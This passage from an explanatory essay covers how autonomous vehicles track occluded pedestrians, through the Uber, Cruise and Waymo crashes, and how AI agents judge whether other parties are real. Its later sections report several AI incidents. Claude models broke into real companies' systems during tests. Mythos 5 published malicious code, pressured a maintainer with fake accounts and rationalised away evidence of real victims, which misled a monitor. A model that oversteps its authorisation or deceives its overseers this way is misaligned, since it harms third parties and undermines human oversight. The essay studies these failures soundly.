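Ju and colleagues then added a correction to another tracker, TrackTrack. While two people overlap heavily, the software stops updating its record of what each looks like. It then uses the saved records to check whether the tracks have been swapped, and corrects any swap. The correction shortened the average error from 22.9 frames to 18.3, and the share of errors lasting more than ten frames fell from 37% to 30%.

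However, the number of switches rose from 236 to 308. Multiplying by their average length gives about 5,400 frames of wrong identity before the correction and 5,650 after it, so the total hardly changed. By the measure behind IDF1, the number of correctly identified observations rose slightly, from 42,144 to 42,305. Shorter errors help a vehicle predict where people will walk, but for the hospital robot, each extra switch is another chance to film somebody who refused.

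### Tempe, 2018

On the test videos, a tracker usually follows one class of object, such as people. A vehicle's software must also classify each object, and in the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the software erased the object's history when it changed the object's label.

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The SUV had been approaching at about 45 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, gives a timed record of what the software did.

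The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
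|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the SUV's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its way |

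The woman was walking across the road throughout, and a few of her positions taken together would have shown this. But each time the software changed her label, it in effect started a new track with no history. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only if it had labelled that person a pedestrian continuously.

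Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use 0.3 and 0.1 seconds of history, and it still predicted that she would move along the lane. The wrong label caused separate errors by erasing her past positions and by supplying the wrong goal. She remained among the objects to avoid, since the SUV was meant to avoid vehicles and bicycles as well.

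The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had designed it to then wait one second before braking. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake or swerve violently, so the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The operator got no alert when the pause began, and the SUV travelled about 19 metres during it. By the end of the pause, the hardest braking that Uber allowed could not prevent the collision. In that situation, the design called only for an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, with no hard braking to soften the impact.

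Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes. It also added crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal, removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version contained other changes, so the test does not show how much difference the retained history made. Uber also reported that removing the pause did not increase false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

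The tracking fault was one of several failures. The NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by a video streaming on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

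They also list Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures to keep them attentive. Further factors were the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

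### San Francisco, 2023

Five years later, a driverless car operated by Cruise lost track of a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, and Koopman (2024) drew on it in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* to present a combined timeline and critique the car's design.

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a self-driving Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the road ahead of them against the signal. The Cruise car had been tracking her for about 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her at roughly 22 mph and threw her towards the Cruise car's lane. Within a second of that impact, the Cruise software was tracking her only intermittently. It last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car also hit her, at 18.6 mph.

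Exponent concluded that the second collision may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman points out that, by Exponent's calculation, the car would not have touched the woman if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car began to brake only 0.25 seconds before impact.

The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but to pull over to the edge of the road after a less serious collision from the side. It located the impact using the positions of tracked objects just beforehand. The car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg at that point, and her track put her in the wrong place, so the software recorded a side collision.

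The car ran over her, stopped, and moved off again about a twentieth of a second later. It dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before unusual wheel movement triggered a stop. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place.

Before the impact, the software labelled and tracked the woman intermittently, which left it with an unknown object that it did not track accurately. But Exponent found that the changing labels did not contribute to what the car did after the collision, because at that stage Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person. This did not protect the woman, who was severely injured, because the software had her position wrong.

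The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time she was under the car. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Koopman writes that the car's behavior was consistent with "forgetting" that a pedestrian was nearby. He recommends that a car not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath. He also thinks a short wait for remote staff would have been justified. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise commissioned the investigation, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the published account shows the company in the best possible light.

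### When a track ends but the person may still be there

A tracker drops a track when it stops finding matching detections. The person may have left, or may still be there but out of the sensors' view. The less likely the detector would be to miss a person who had stayed, the more strongly the missing detections suggest that the person left.

Suppose a loader was certainly behind the van one second ago, and there is a 5% chance they have since left. The detector now reports nobody for ten frames in a row. Suppose also that, with a clear view, it has a 1% chance of missing a loader in all ten frames, which allows for misses that repeat from frame to frame. If the view is clear, the probability that the loader is still there falls from 95% to 0.0095/0.0595, or about 16%. If a pallet blocks the view completely, the detector would report nobody whether or not the loader had left, so the probability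 stays at 95%. A tracker that drops tracks after a fixed number of frames without a detection would treat both cases the same.

A track leading out through the gate would be better evidence that somebody has gone, as would a clear view of every place they could have reached. They could have gone no further than their top speed multiplied by the time since they were last seen. In San Francisco, about 2.1 seconds passed between when the software last labelled the woman a pedestrian and when the car moved off again. Even someone running at 6 metres per second could have covered only about 13 metres in that time, and she had just been hit by two cars. The space under the car was well within that distance, and the sensors had not shown that it was empty.

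A vehicle could keep a person on its entity list until it has evidence of this kind. But a false alarm could also stay on the list and keep the van from moving. A van that cannot see underneath itself would need another sensor or a human to check there before it could remove an entry for that area.

The system can keep its entry for a person even after it loses track of who that person is. When a loader has been behind a stack of pallets for a few seconds, the tracker may no longer be able to tell which of two loaders is there. Any consent attached to the track should then lapse, but the rule "harm no person" still applies, because it requires only an entry for somebody behind the pallets.

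## People the sensors have not shown

An unseen person is someone who is present but whom the sensors have not yet detected. For example, someone who was already standing behind the pallets when the van arrived has never had a track. The loader is a different case, because they had a track before the pallets hid them.

After a missed detection, a better detector or a lower threshold might still find the person in the sensor data. If pallets block the sensors' view of a person, the data contain no trace of them, and the system has to infer from other evidence that somebody may be there.

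*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions from 2023 and 2024 between a Waymo car and traffic hidden from it. A city bus hid a car in the first, a delivery truck hid a cyclist in the second, and an SUV hid a car turning left in the third. The reports mention only minor injuries and assign no blame.

### Inferring what nobody has observed

Russell's example from astronomy, the discovery of Neptune, shows how this kind of inference works. By the early 19th century, Uranus was straying from its calculated path. As *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) recounts, Urbain Le Verrier allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn and still found a gap between prediction and observation. He rejected other proposed explanations, such as errors in the old data or a massive moon, and concluded that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus.

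Astronomers found Neptune in 1846, close to its predicted position, but according to *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), the predicted planet was too heavy and its orbit too wide. Such errors matter little for the rule "harm no person", since a van can avoid a hidden person knowing only where they might be.

The same reasoning can also produce a false alarm. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014) compares Neptune with Vulcan, a planet that astronomers proposed to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the oddity without it.

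On a street or in a yard, evidence for an unseen person varies in strength. A blocked line of sight is the weakest, because it gives no reason to think that anyone is there. It only shows where an empty entity list is not evidence that nobody is there. Engineers often record hidden areas on a grid map. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) gives a grid cell the value 1 if the sensors show it to be occupied, 0 if they show it to be free, and 0.5 if it is hidden. The 0.5 means that the cell's state is unknown, not that it has a 50% chance of being occupied. If 20 hidden cells each had an independent 50% chance, at least one would almost certainly be occupied, and the van would have to treat every parked lorry as hiding somebody.

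Better evidence comes from traces, such as a ball that rolls out from between parked cars or an unoccupied forklift with its engine running, and from the behaviour of others, such as a driver who brakes for no visible reason. Time and place affect the probability that someone is there even before any such evidence appears. A gap between parked cars outside a school is more likely to hide a child at 8:30 in the morning than at midnight.

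### Planning for the worst case

Worst-case planning sets aside how likely a hidden person is and considers only what such a person could do. *OA-MPC* (2022) describes a version for robots with a laser scanner, which works in four steps:

1. Find the edges of the hidden areas. The software compares neighbouring laser readings. If one beam returns from 4 metres away and the next from 12, a hidden area begins behind the nearer object.
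2. Place a possible person on each edge. Anyone deeper inside the hidden area would need longer to come out, so a plan that is safe for a person at the edge is safe for them too.
3. Compute how far that person could move. The designer sets a top speed to suit the surroundings, and the area the person could have reached grows with every moment of the plan.
4. Choose a path that stays out of that area at each moment, drive the first part of it, and start again with a new scan.

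The method doesn't require a separate calculation of how many people are hidden, because the area they could reach is the same for one person as for fifty.

Nyberg and colleagues add a condition to guarantee safety. The car may begin a manoeuvre only if, at the end of it, the car could still brake to a stop without touching any position that other traffic might have reached. If no manoeuvre meets this condition, the car makes the stop it checked one step earlier. A car that starts in a safe state therefore always has a safe stop available.

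The guarantee depends on the sensors detecting everything in their line of sight and on hidden traffic staying within the assumed limits on speed and acceleration. It therefore covers people who are hidden from the sensors, but not people in view whom the sensors fail to detect. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that future work could also treat a margin at the edge of the visible area as hidden, which would allow for some perception errors.

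### Weighing each hidden area

The probabilistic method starts from the same hidden areas but gives each one a probability that somebody is in it and will come out while the vehicle passes. The software then works out how likely and how severe a collision would be at each possible speed. It picks a speed that keeps the risk below a limit, or one that best balances risk and delay.

The probabilities can come from records of ordinary traffic. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) takes this approach, on the grounds that worst-case methods often overestimate risk because they lack such information.

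*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) notes that probabilistic planners can drive less cautiously but do not guarantee safety. Nyberg and colleagues add that many of these planners sample possible futures, a method that handles rare events badly. If a child runs out in one future in 1,000, a planner that samples 1,000 futures has a 37% chance of sampling none in which the child does.

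### A blind corner in the loading yard

Suppose the van drives round a corner between two warehouses and can see 15 metres of lane ahead at every moment. It starts to brake 0.2 seconds after a person appears, and then loses 5 metres per second of speed every second. (Nyberg and colleagues use both figures in a simulation.) The person comes straight towards the van at speed *w*. If the van is travelling at speed *v*, it stops in time when

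0.2v + v²/10 + w(0.2 + v/5) ≤ 15

The first two terms give the distance the van covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the person covers in the same time. If the person walks at 1.5 metres per second, the van may drive at up to 9.9 metres per second (22 mph). If the person runs at 6 metres per second, the limit is 6.7 metres per second (15 mph). A worst-case planner that allows for runners never takes the corner faster than 15 mph.

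For the probabilistic planner, suppose that one in ten people who come round the corner is running and the rest are walking, and that the operator accepts a collision on at most one pass in 10,000.

| Chance that somebody is coming round the corner | Worst-case limit | Probabilistic limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 mph | 15 mph |
| 1 in 2,000 | 15 mph | 22 mph |
| 1 in 50,000 | 15 mph | None |

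In the second row, a van at 22 mph can stop for walkers but not for runners, and it meets a runner on one pass in 20,000, a rate the operator accepts. In the third row, the planner drives as if nobody could be there, but a fleet that takes such corners 50,000 times a day would meet somebody about once a day.

The result also depends on the estimate. If the 1 in 2,000 figure comes from quiet afternoons, but the van arrives at a change of shift, when the true figure is 1 in 100, the van meets a runner it can't stop for once in 1,000 passes, ten times the rate the operator agreed to. The worst-case limit stays the same at any hour, as long as nobody runs faster than 6 metres per second.

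### Could the van ever move?

The usual objection to worst-case planning is that it brings the vehicle to a halt. If the van can see only 5 metres ahead, the formula lowers its speed limit to about 5 mph when allowing for runners. At 1.2 metres the limit is zero, because a runner covers that distance before the van starts to brake. A van driving past parked cars comes about that close to a gap every few metres, so if it allowed for a runner in each one, it would never reach the end of the street.

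Planning earlier can help. Nyberg and colleagues compared three planners in a simulation where a car approached the crest of a hill at 14 metres per second while its view ahead shrank from 50 metres to 15. The first planner ignored hidden traffic, kept its speed, and could not stop for a stationary car beyond the crest. The second had a separate safety check, which made an emergency stop after about two seconds whether or not a car was there. The third took hidden traffic into account when choosing its speed, so it slowed down gradually, never triggered the safety check, and could still stop in time.

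A system can also use what its sensors showed a moment ago. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) allows for a hidden obstacle only in places that are outside the area the sensors now show to be free and that the obstacle could have reached from somewhere already hidden. Suppose the van had a full view of a gap two seconds ago and it was empty. Anyone in the gap now must have come from a hidden place within 12 metres, even if they ran. If there is no such place, the gap is still empty. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* reports numerical experiments in which this kind of reasoning let a vehicle drive much more efficiently while staying safe under the assumptions made. This reasoning helps little with the far side of a parked car, which the van has never seen.

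Planners can narrow the worst case further by assuming that hidden road users obey the traffic rules, as Nyberg and colleagues do. This assumption works better for cars, which mostly keep to lanes, than for pedestrians. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allows for pedestrians at any hidden point, including pedestrians who, like the woman in Tempe, are away from any pavement or crosswalk.

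A planner can also combine the two methods. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) tested a worst-case planner at three simulated intersections, where it prevented every collision and still kept the vehicle moving at a reasonable pace. The paper proposes using probability to improve comfort within the limits set by the worst case. The vehicle could approach faster where a conflict is unlikely, with a harsher emergency stop available if needed, and slow down sooner where a conflict is likely.

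These replies are convincing for intersections and hill crests but weaker for a child standing a metre from the lane behind a parked car. In that case, the designer has to assume a lower top speed for hidden people or accept some chance of a low-speed collision, and either choice weakens the guarantee.

### Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five vehicles queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo's lane, and quickly crossed the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The regulator, the National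 Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the SUV as double-parked.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car's software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. If so, she was unseen until she stepped out, and the system then responded at once, with no missed detection. Waymo adds that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

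That comparison covers how fast a driver reacts once the girl is in view, not whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly. Koopman objects in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and so avoided the panic stop. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wants Waymo to release its video, which could show what the girl was doing before she came out from behind the SUV.

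A slightly slower car could have stopped in time. Brakes have to remove a car's energy of motion, which grows with the square of its speed. Since 17² − 6² is 253, or about 15.9², the braking that slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 would have stopped a car travelling at just under 16 mph. This assumes that the girl appeared at the same distance and that the car braked equally hard.

The car was in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of one with a 15 mph limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably exceeding the 15 mph limit moments earlier. The NTSB's preliminary report gives only the 17 mph figure. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, defends the car's speed in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.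 He points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people driving in school zones, and that a faster car would have hit the child much harder.

NHTSA (2026) opened its investigation on January 28 to establish whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". Its opening document mentions the drop-off hour, other children nearby, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. A car could have observed all of these before the girl appeared, and together they make it more likely that a child is behind a stopped vehicle. NHTSA also plans to examine how the software is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact.

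Neither agency has published a conclusion. In September 2026 the NTSB still described all aspects of the crash as under investigation on its web page, with no probable cause determined. As of early December there was no sign that NHTSA had closed or escalated its investigation. In November NHTSA opened a separate recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles about school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

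### Agents who come and go

Researchers call a multi-agent system open when agents can join or leave while it is running. An online auction is open, but its software registers every new bidder, so its list of entities stays complete. In a loading yard, the list can be incomplete because nobody registers the people who walk in.

The model by Nyberg and colleagues divides all other traffic into two sets: the states of road users the car can see, and every state a hidden road user might be in. At each step, the software works out where the members of both sets could go next, then sorts them by whether they fall within the car's field of view. A cyclist who rides into view joins the first set, and one who passes behind a lorry moves to the second, so the software still accounts for them.

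A system can also infer a hidden person from their effect on somebody else, as Le Verrier did with planets. For *People as Sensors* (2017), people drove towards a crosswalk where a pedestrian might step out from behind a bus stop. The pedestrian appeared in only half of the trials, so that drivers could not anticipate it. The researchers recorded what each driver did and where the pedestrian was, and trained a model of how drivers act when the road ahead is clear or occupied. A second vehicle, whose view the first one blocks, can then use the model in reverse. A pedestrian is more likely to be there if the driver in front slows down, and less likely if the driver speeds up. The 2021 paper with the grid map extends the idea to several drivers at once and uses their behaviour to replace the 0.5 in hidden cells with better estimates.

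When a driver slows down, the probability that a pedestrian is present depends on how common pedestrians are. Suppose drivers slow down 80% of the time when there is a pedestrian and 20% of the time when there is not. If pedestrians are present half the time, as in the experiment, seeing a driver slow down raises the probability of a pedestrian from 50% to 80%. On a street where a pedestrian is present 1% of the time, it raises the probability only to about 4%. If the driver on that street does not slow down, the probability falls from 1% to about 0.25%.

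Relying on the lower figure is more dangerous, because the driver in front may not have noticed the pedestrian either. A designer could have the system raise its estimate when that driver brakes but not lower it when the driver keeps going. The estimate would then be too high on average, which is the safer error for the rule "harm no person".

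## Telling real people and organisations from simulated ones

A driverless van may have to guess whether anyone is standing behind a bus. An AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using websites) more often encounters the other party directly, through a company's web page or a message from a software maintainer, but may not know whether that party is real. Developers train and test agents in simulations full of invented companies and staff, and sometimes a real company appears in one.

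The rule "harm no person" doesn't cover invented people. An agent that applies the rule to each entry in its entity list therefore needs an extra condition: if x is a person, *and x is real*, then action *a* must not harm x.

If the agent judges a real party to be fictional, the check skips that party even though it is on the list, just as it skips a person whom a detector has labelled a pallet. If the agent judges a fictional party to be real, this false alarm may lead it to refuse a legitimate exercise, and the people running the test may underestimate what it can do. An agent can also harm a party that it never put on the list, such as the unknown owner of a file it deletes.

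Agents can also lead people to mistake a fictional party for a real one. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic AI model, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote as a witness who recalled seeing someone in the area. Its instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classifies such episodes as sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted, which is a different fault from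 the model mistaking a fictional party for a real one.

### Three incidents in 141,006 test runs

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and accessed the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

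All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model was instructed to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt said that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the model could reach the internet, and therefore real systems, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment.

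In four of the runs, the model Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. Each time, it eventually recognised that the company's system was real but carried on. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, the most serious impact that Anthropic found. The model had also mistakenly assumed that one name meant one entity, as a closed universe allows, and so treated the fictional and real companies as the same.

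Mythos 5, a more capable model, published malicious code on PyPI, a public software library, to get the fictional company to install it. Beforehand, it had written in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections and took the systems' date, 2026, as a sign that somebody had staged the scene.

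The code stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new software for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that scanner to enter more of the company's systems. The model had not targeted this company and did not know it existed when it published the code. The company was therefore not on the model's entity list, so judging every entry correctly would not have protected it. When scanners began installing the code, the model noticed them but took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

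Mythos 5 could still have expected victims without knowing who they were. Strangers install software from a public library all the time, so anyone who publishes there can infer that some will install the new code, much as a driver outside a school can infer that a child may be behind a parked car.

The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, also lost contact with its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the company's account had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

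In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. It called the models' belief that they were in a simulation "arguably" reasonable, given their prompt. Anthropic also saw a pattern consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three cases. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise says that both companies' models seemed to be trying to finish their assigned tests, with no sign of goals of their own.

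### What changed in September

In September 2026 Anthropic published a much longer assessment, adding a fourth incident and withdrawing part of the July explanation. The July search had missed some runs, including one from January 2026 with an early version of Opus 4.6. A further search of about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) found no other case of similar severity.

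The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine and read personal information about one individual. In its reasoning, the model never described the environment as simulated. It treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody unrelated in only 1%. A real party can thus lose the rule's protection if the agent takes it for a participant, even if the agent never judges it fictional.

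Anthropic concluded that, for the three earlier incidents, it had inferred the models' beliefs too confidently from what they said they believed. It now attributes the models' behaviour to *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

Part of the evidence for bias comes from comparing a model's labels during a task with the labels that separate copies gave the same observations. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled an observation as a sign of the real internet in three cases, or 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed each observation to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run, they classed 79% as coming from real systems. The research model labelled 31% of its observations as real while deliberating, and separate copies labelled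 66% as real. Both models could therefore recognise signs of real systems, but they did so less often in the middle of a task.

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the code, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the code, at around action 1,400. The evidence had not weakened over that time. The model also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read (27% of answers, against 13%).

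Tools that read a model's internal activity gave weaker evidence. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The tool's descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

### Does a correct belief stop the action?

If a false belief had been the only cause of the attacks, correcting it should have stopped them. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcripts at selected points and letting the models continue from there.

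| Model | What the researchers added | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Said that it might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet | Never published the code by the original route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
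| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Engaged with the real system in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | Engaged in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | Never engaged |
| Research model | An opening line in its own reasoning that the target was real | Stopped in every replay, compared with 5.5% before |

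Mythos 5 did not stop until it got an explicit statement, and an agent on the real internet will rarely get one. For Opus 4.7, the important question was whether it had permission. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

The most reassuring part of the July account is that the research model stopped of its own accord. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, as the last row shows. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of a stop within 200 actions would be 68%. If the decisions are strongly correlated, the model might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

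An instruction to stay within scope also quickly lost much of its effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task was the last thing it had read, but in 40% after it had taken three more turns.

The model's account of its situation also misled the software Anthropic uses to look for dangerous behaviour after a run. This monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of which entities are real will repeat the agent's errors.

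Anthropic found no single cause. It suspects that models in doubt tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulations. It also regrets that Mythos 5's final training left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Another possible cause is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how training scores its work. In a simplified recreation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models tested attacked the simulated platform, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

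Tests outside Anthropic had similar results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but caused no real-world harm.

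Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Better judgement about who is real would therefore not be enough to prevent such attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though Mythos 5 stood out.

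### A 5 percent chance of a real victim

Even an honest and well-founded belief that a party is simulated may not justify harming them. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a company is simulated. An attack would do a harm of 100 if the company is real and none if it is simulated, and completing the exercise is worth 1 either way. The expected harm is then

0.05 × 100 = 5

which is five times the benefit. If *p* is the probability that the company is simulated, the two are equal when (1 − p) × 100 = 1, so the agent breaks even only at p = 99%. For a harm *H* and a benefit *B*, the attack is worth its risk only if

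p ≥ 1 − B/H

With a harm of 1,000 and the same benefit, the agent would need to be 99.9% sure.

If completing the exercise is worth nothing when the victim is real, the requirement becomes pB ≥ (1 − p)H. With the original numbers, p must then be at least 100/101, or 99.01%, which is almost the same as before. This is also the detector's threshold when one missed person counts as much as 100 false alarms.

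The number of possible victims also matters. If the agent's code would reach 15 companies, each with a 5% chance of being real, the expected number of real companies harmed is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75. This number is the same whether or not the companies' chances of being real are linked. The chance of harming at least one real company is 5% if they are either all real or all simulated, and 54% if each company's chance is independent of the others.

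When researchers paused a Mythos 5 run and asked for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%, the same figure as in the example. When they asked why it was going ahead, it replied that the 5 had been a lazy hedge and the true figure was 1 to 2% or less. It also argued that its next step, registering an account, did no harm in itself. With a harm of 100 and a benefit of 1, the new answer cuts the expected harm from 5 to between 1 and 2, close to the break-even point, although the model had seen no new evidence about the target. In other cases where the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.

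The calculation is only as accurate as the probability used in it, and a rule that depends on this probability gives an agent a motive not to look for evidence that would change it. A high starting probability that an environment is simulated can be correct in training and still be a poor guide elsewhere. Suppose 99 of every 100 environments an agent meets are simulations, and it then observes something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the environment is real rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. A second independent sign of the same strength raises it to about 80%. Anthropic points out that test designers add realistic details on purpose, which makes many signs much weaker than this. But Mythos 5 saw such signs over hundreds of actions, and took the richness of what it found as proof of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

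All this assumes that a large enough benefit can outweigh a risk to a real person. Supporters of absolute limits on risk deny this and would set the threshold above 99%.

### Can anyone test such an agent?

An agent that must be 99% sure that a target is simulated before attacking it would refuse many cybersecurity tests, since a good test looks real. This is a serious problem because developers run these tests to find out what a model could do if someone misused it, and a model that refuses them will look less dangerous than it is.

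If a prompt lists the systems an agent has permission to attack, the agent doesn't need to decide whether they are simulated, because the owner of a real system can also consent to an attack on it. The agent can attack the listed systems at full strength and treat everything else as real. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were part of the exercise. The replays with Opus 4.7 support using explicit limits, since signs of realism had almost no effect on the model but a clear prohibition stopped it completely.

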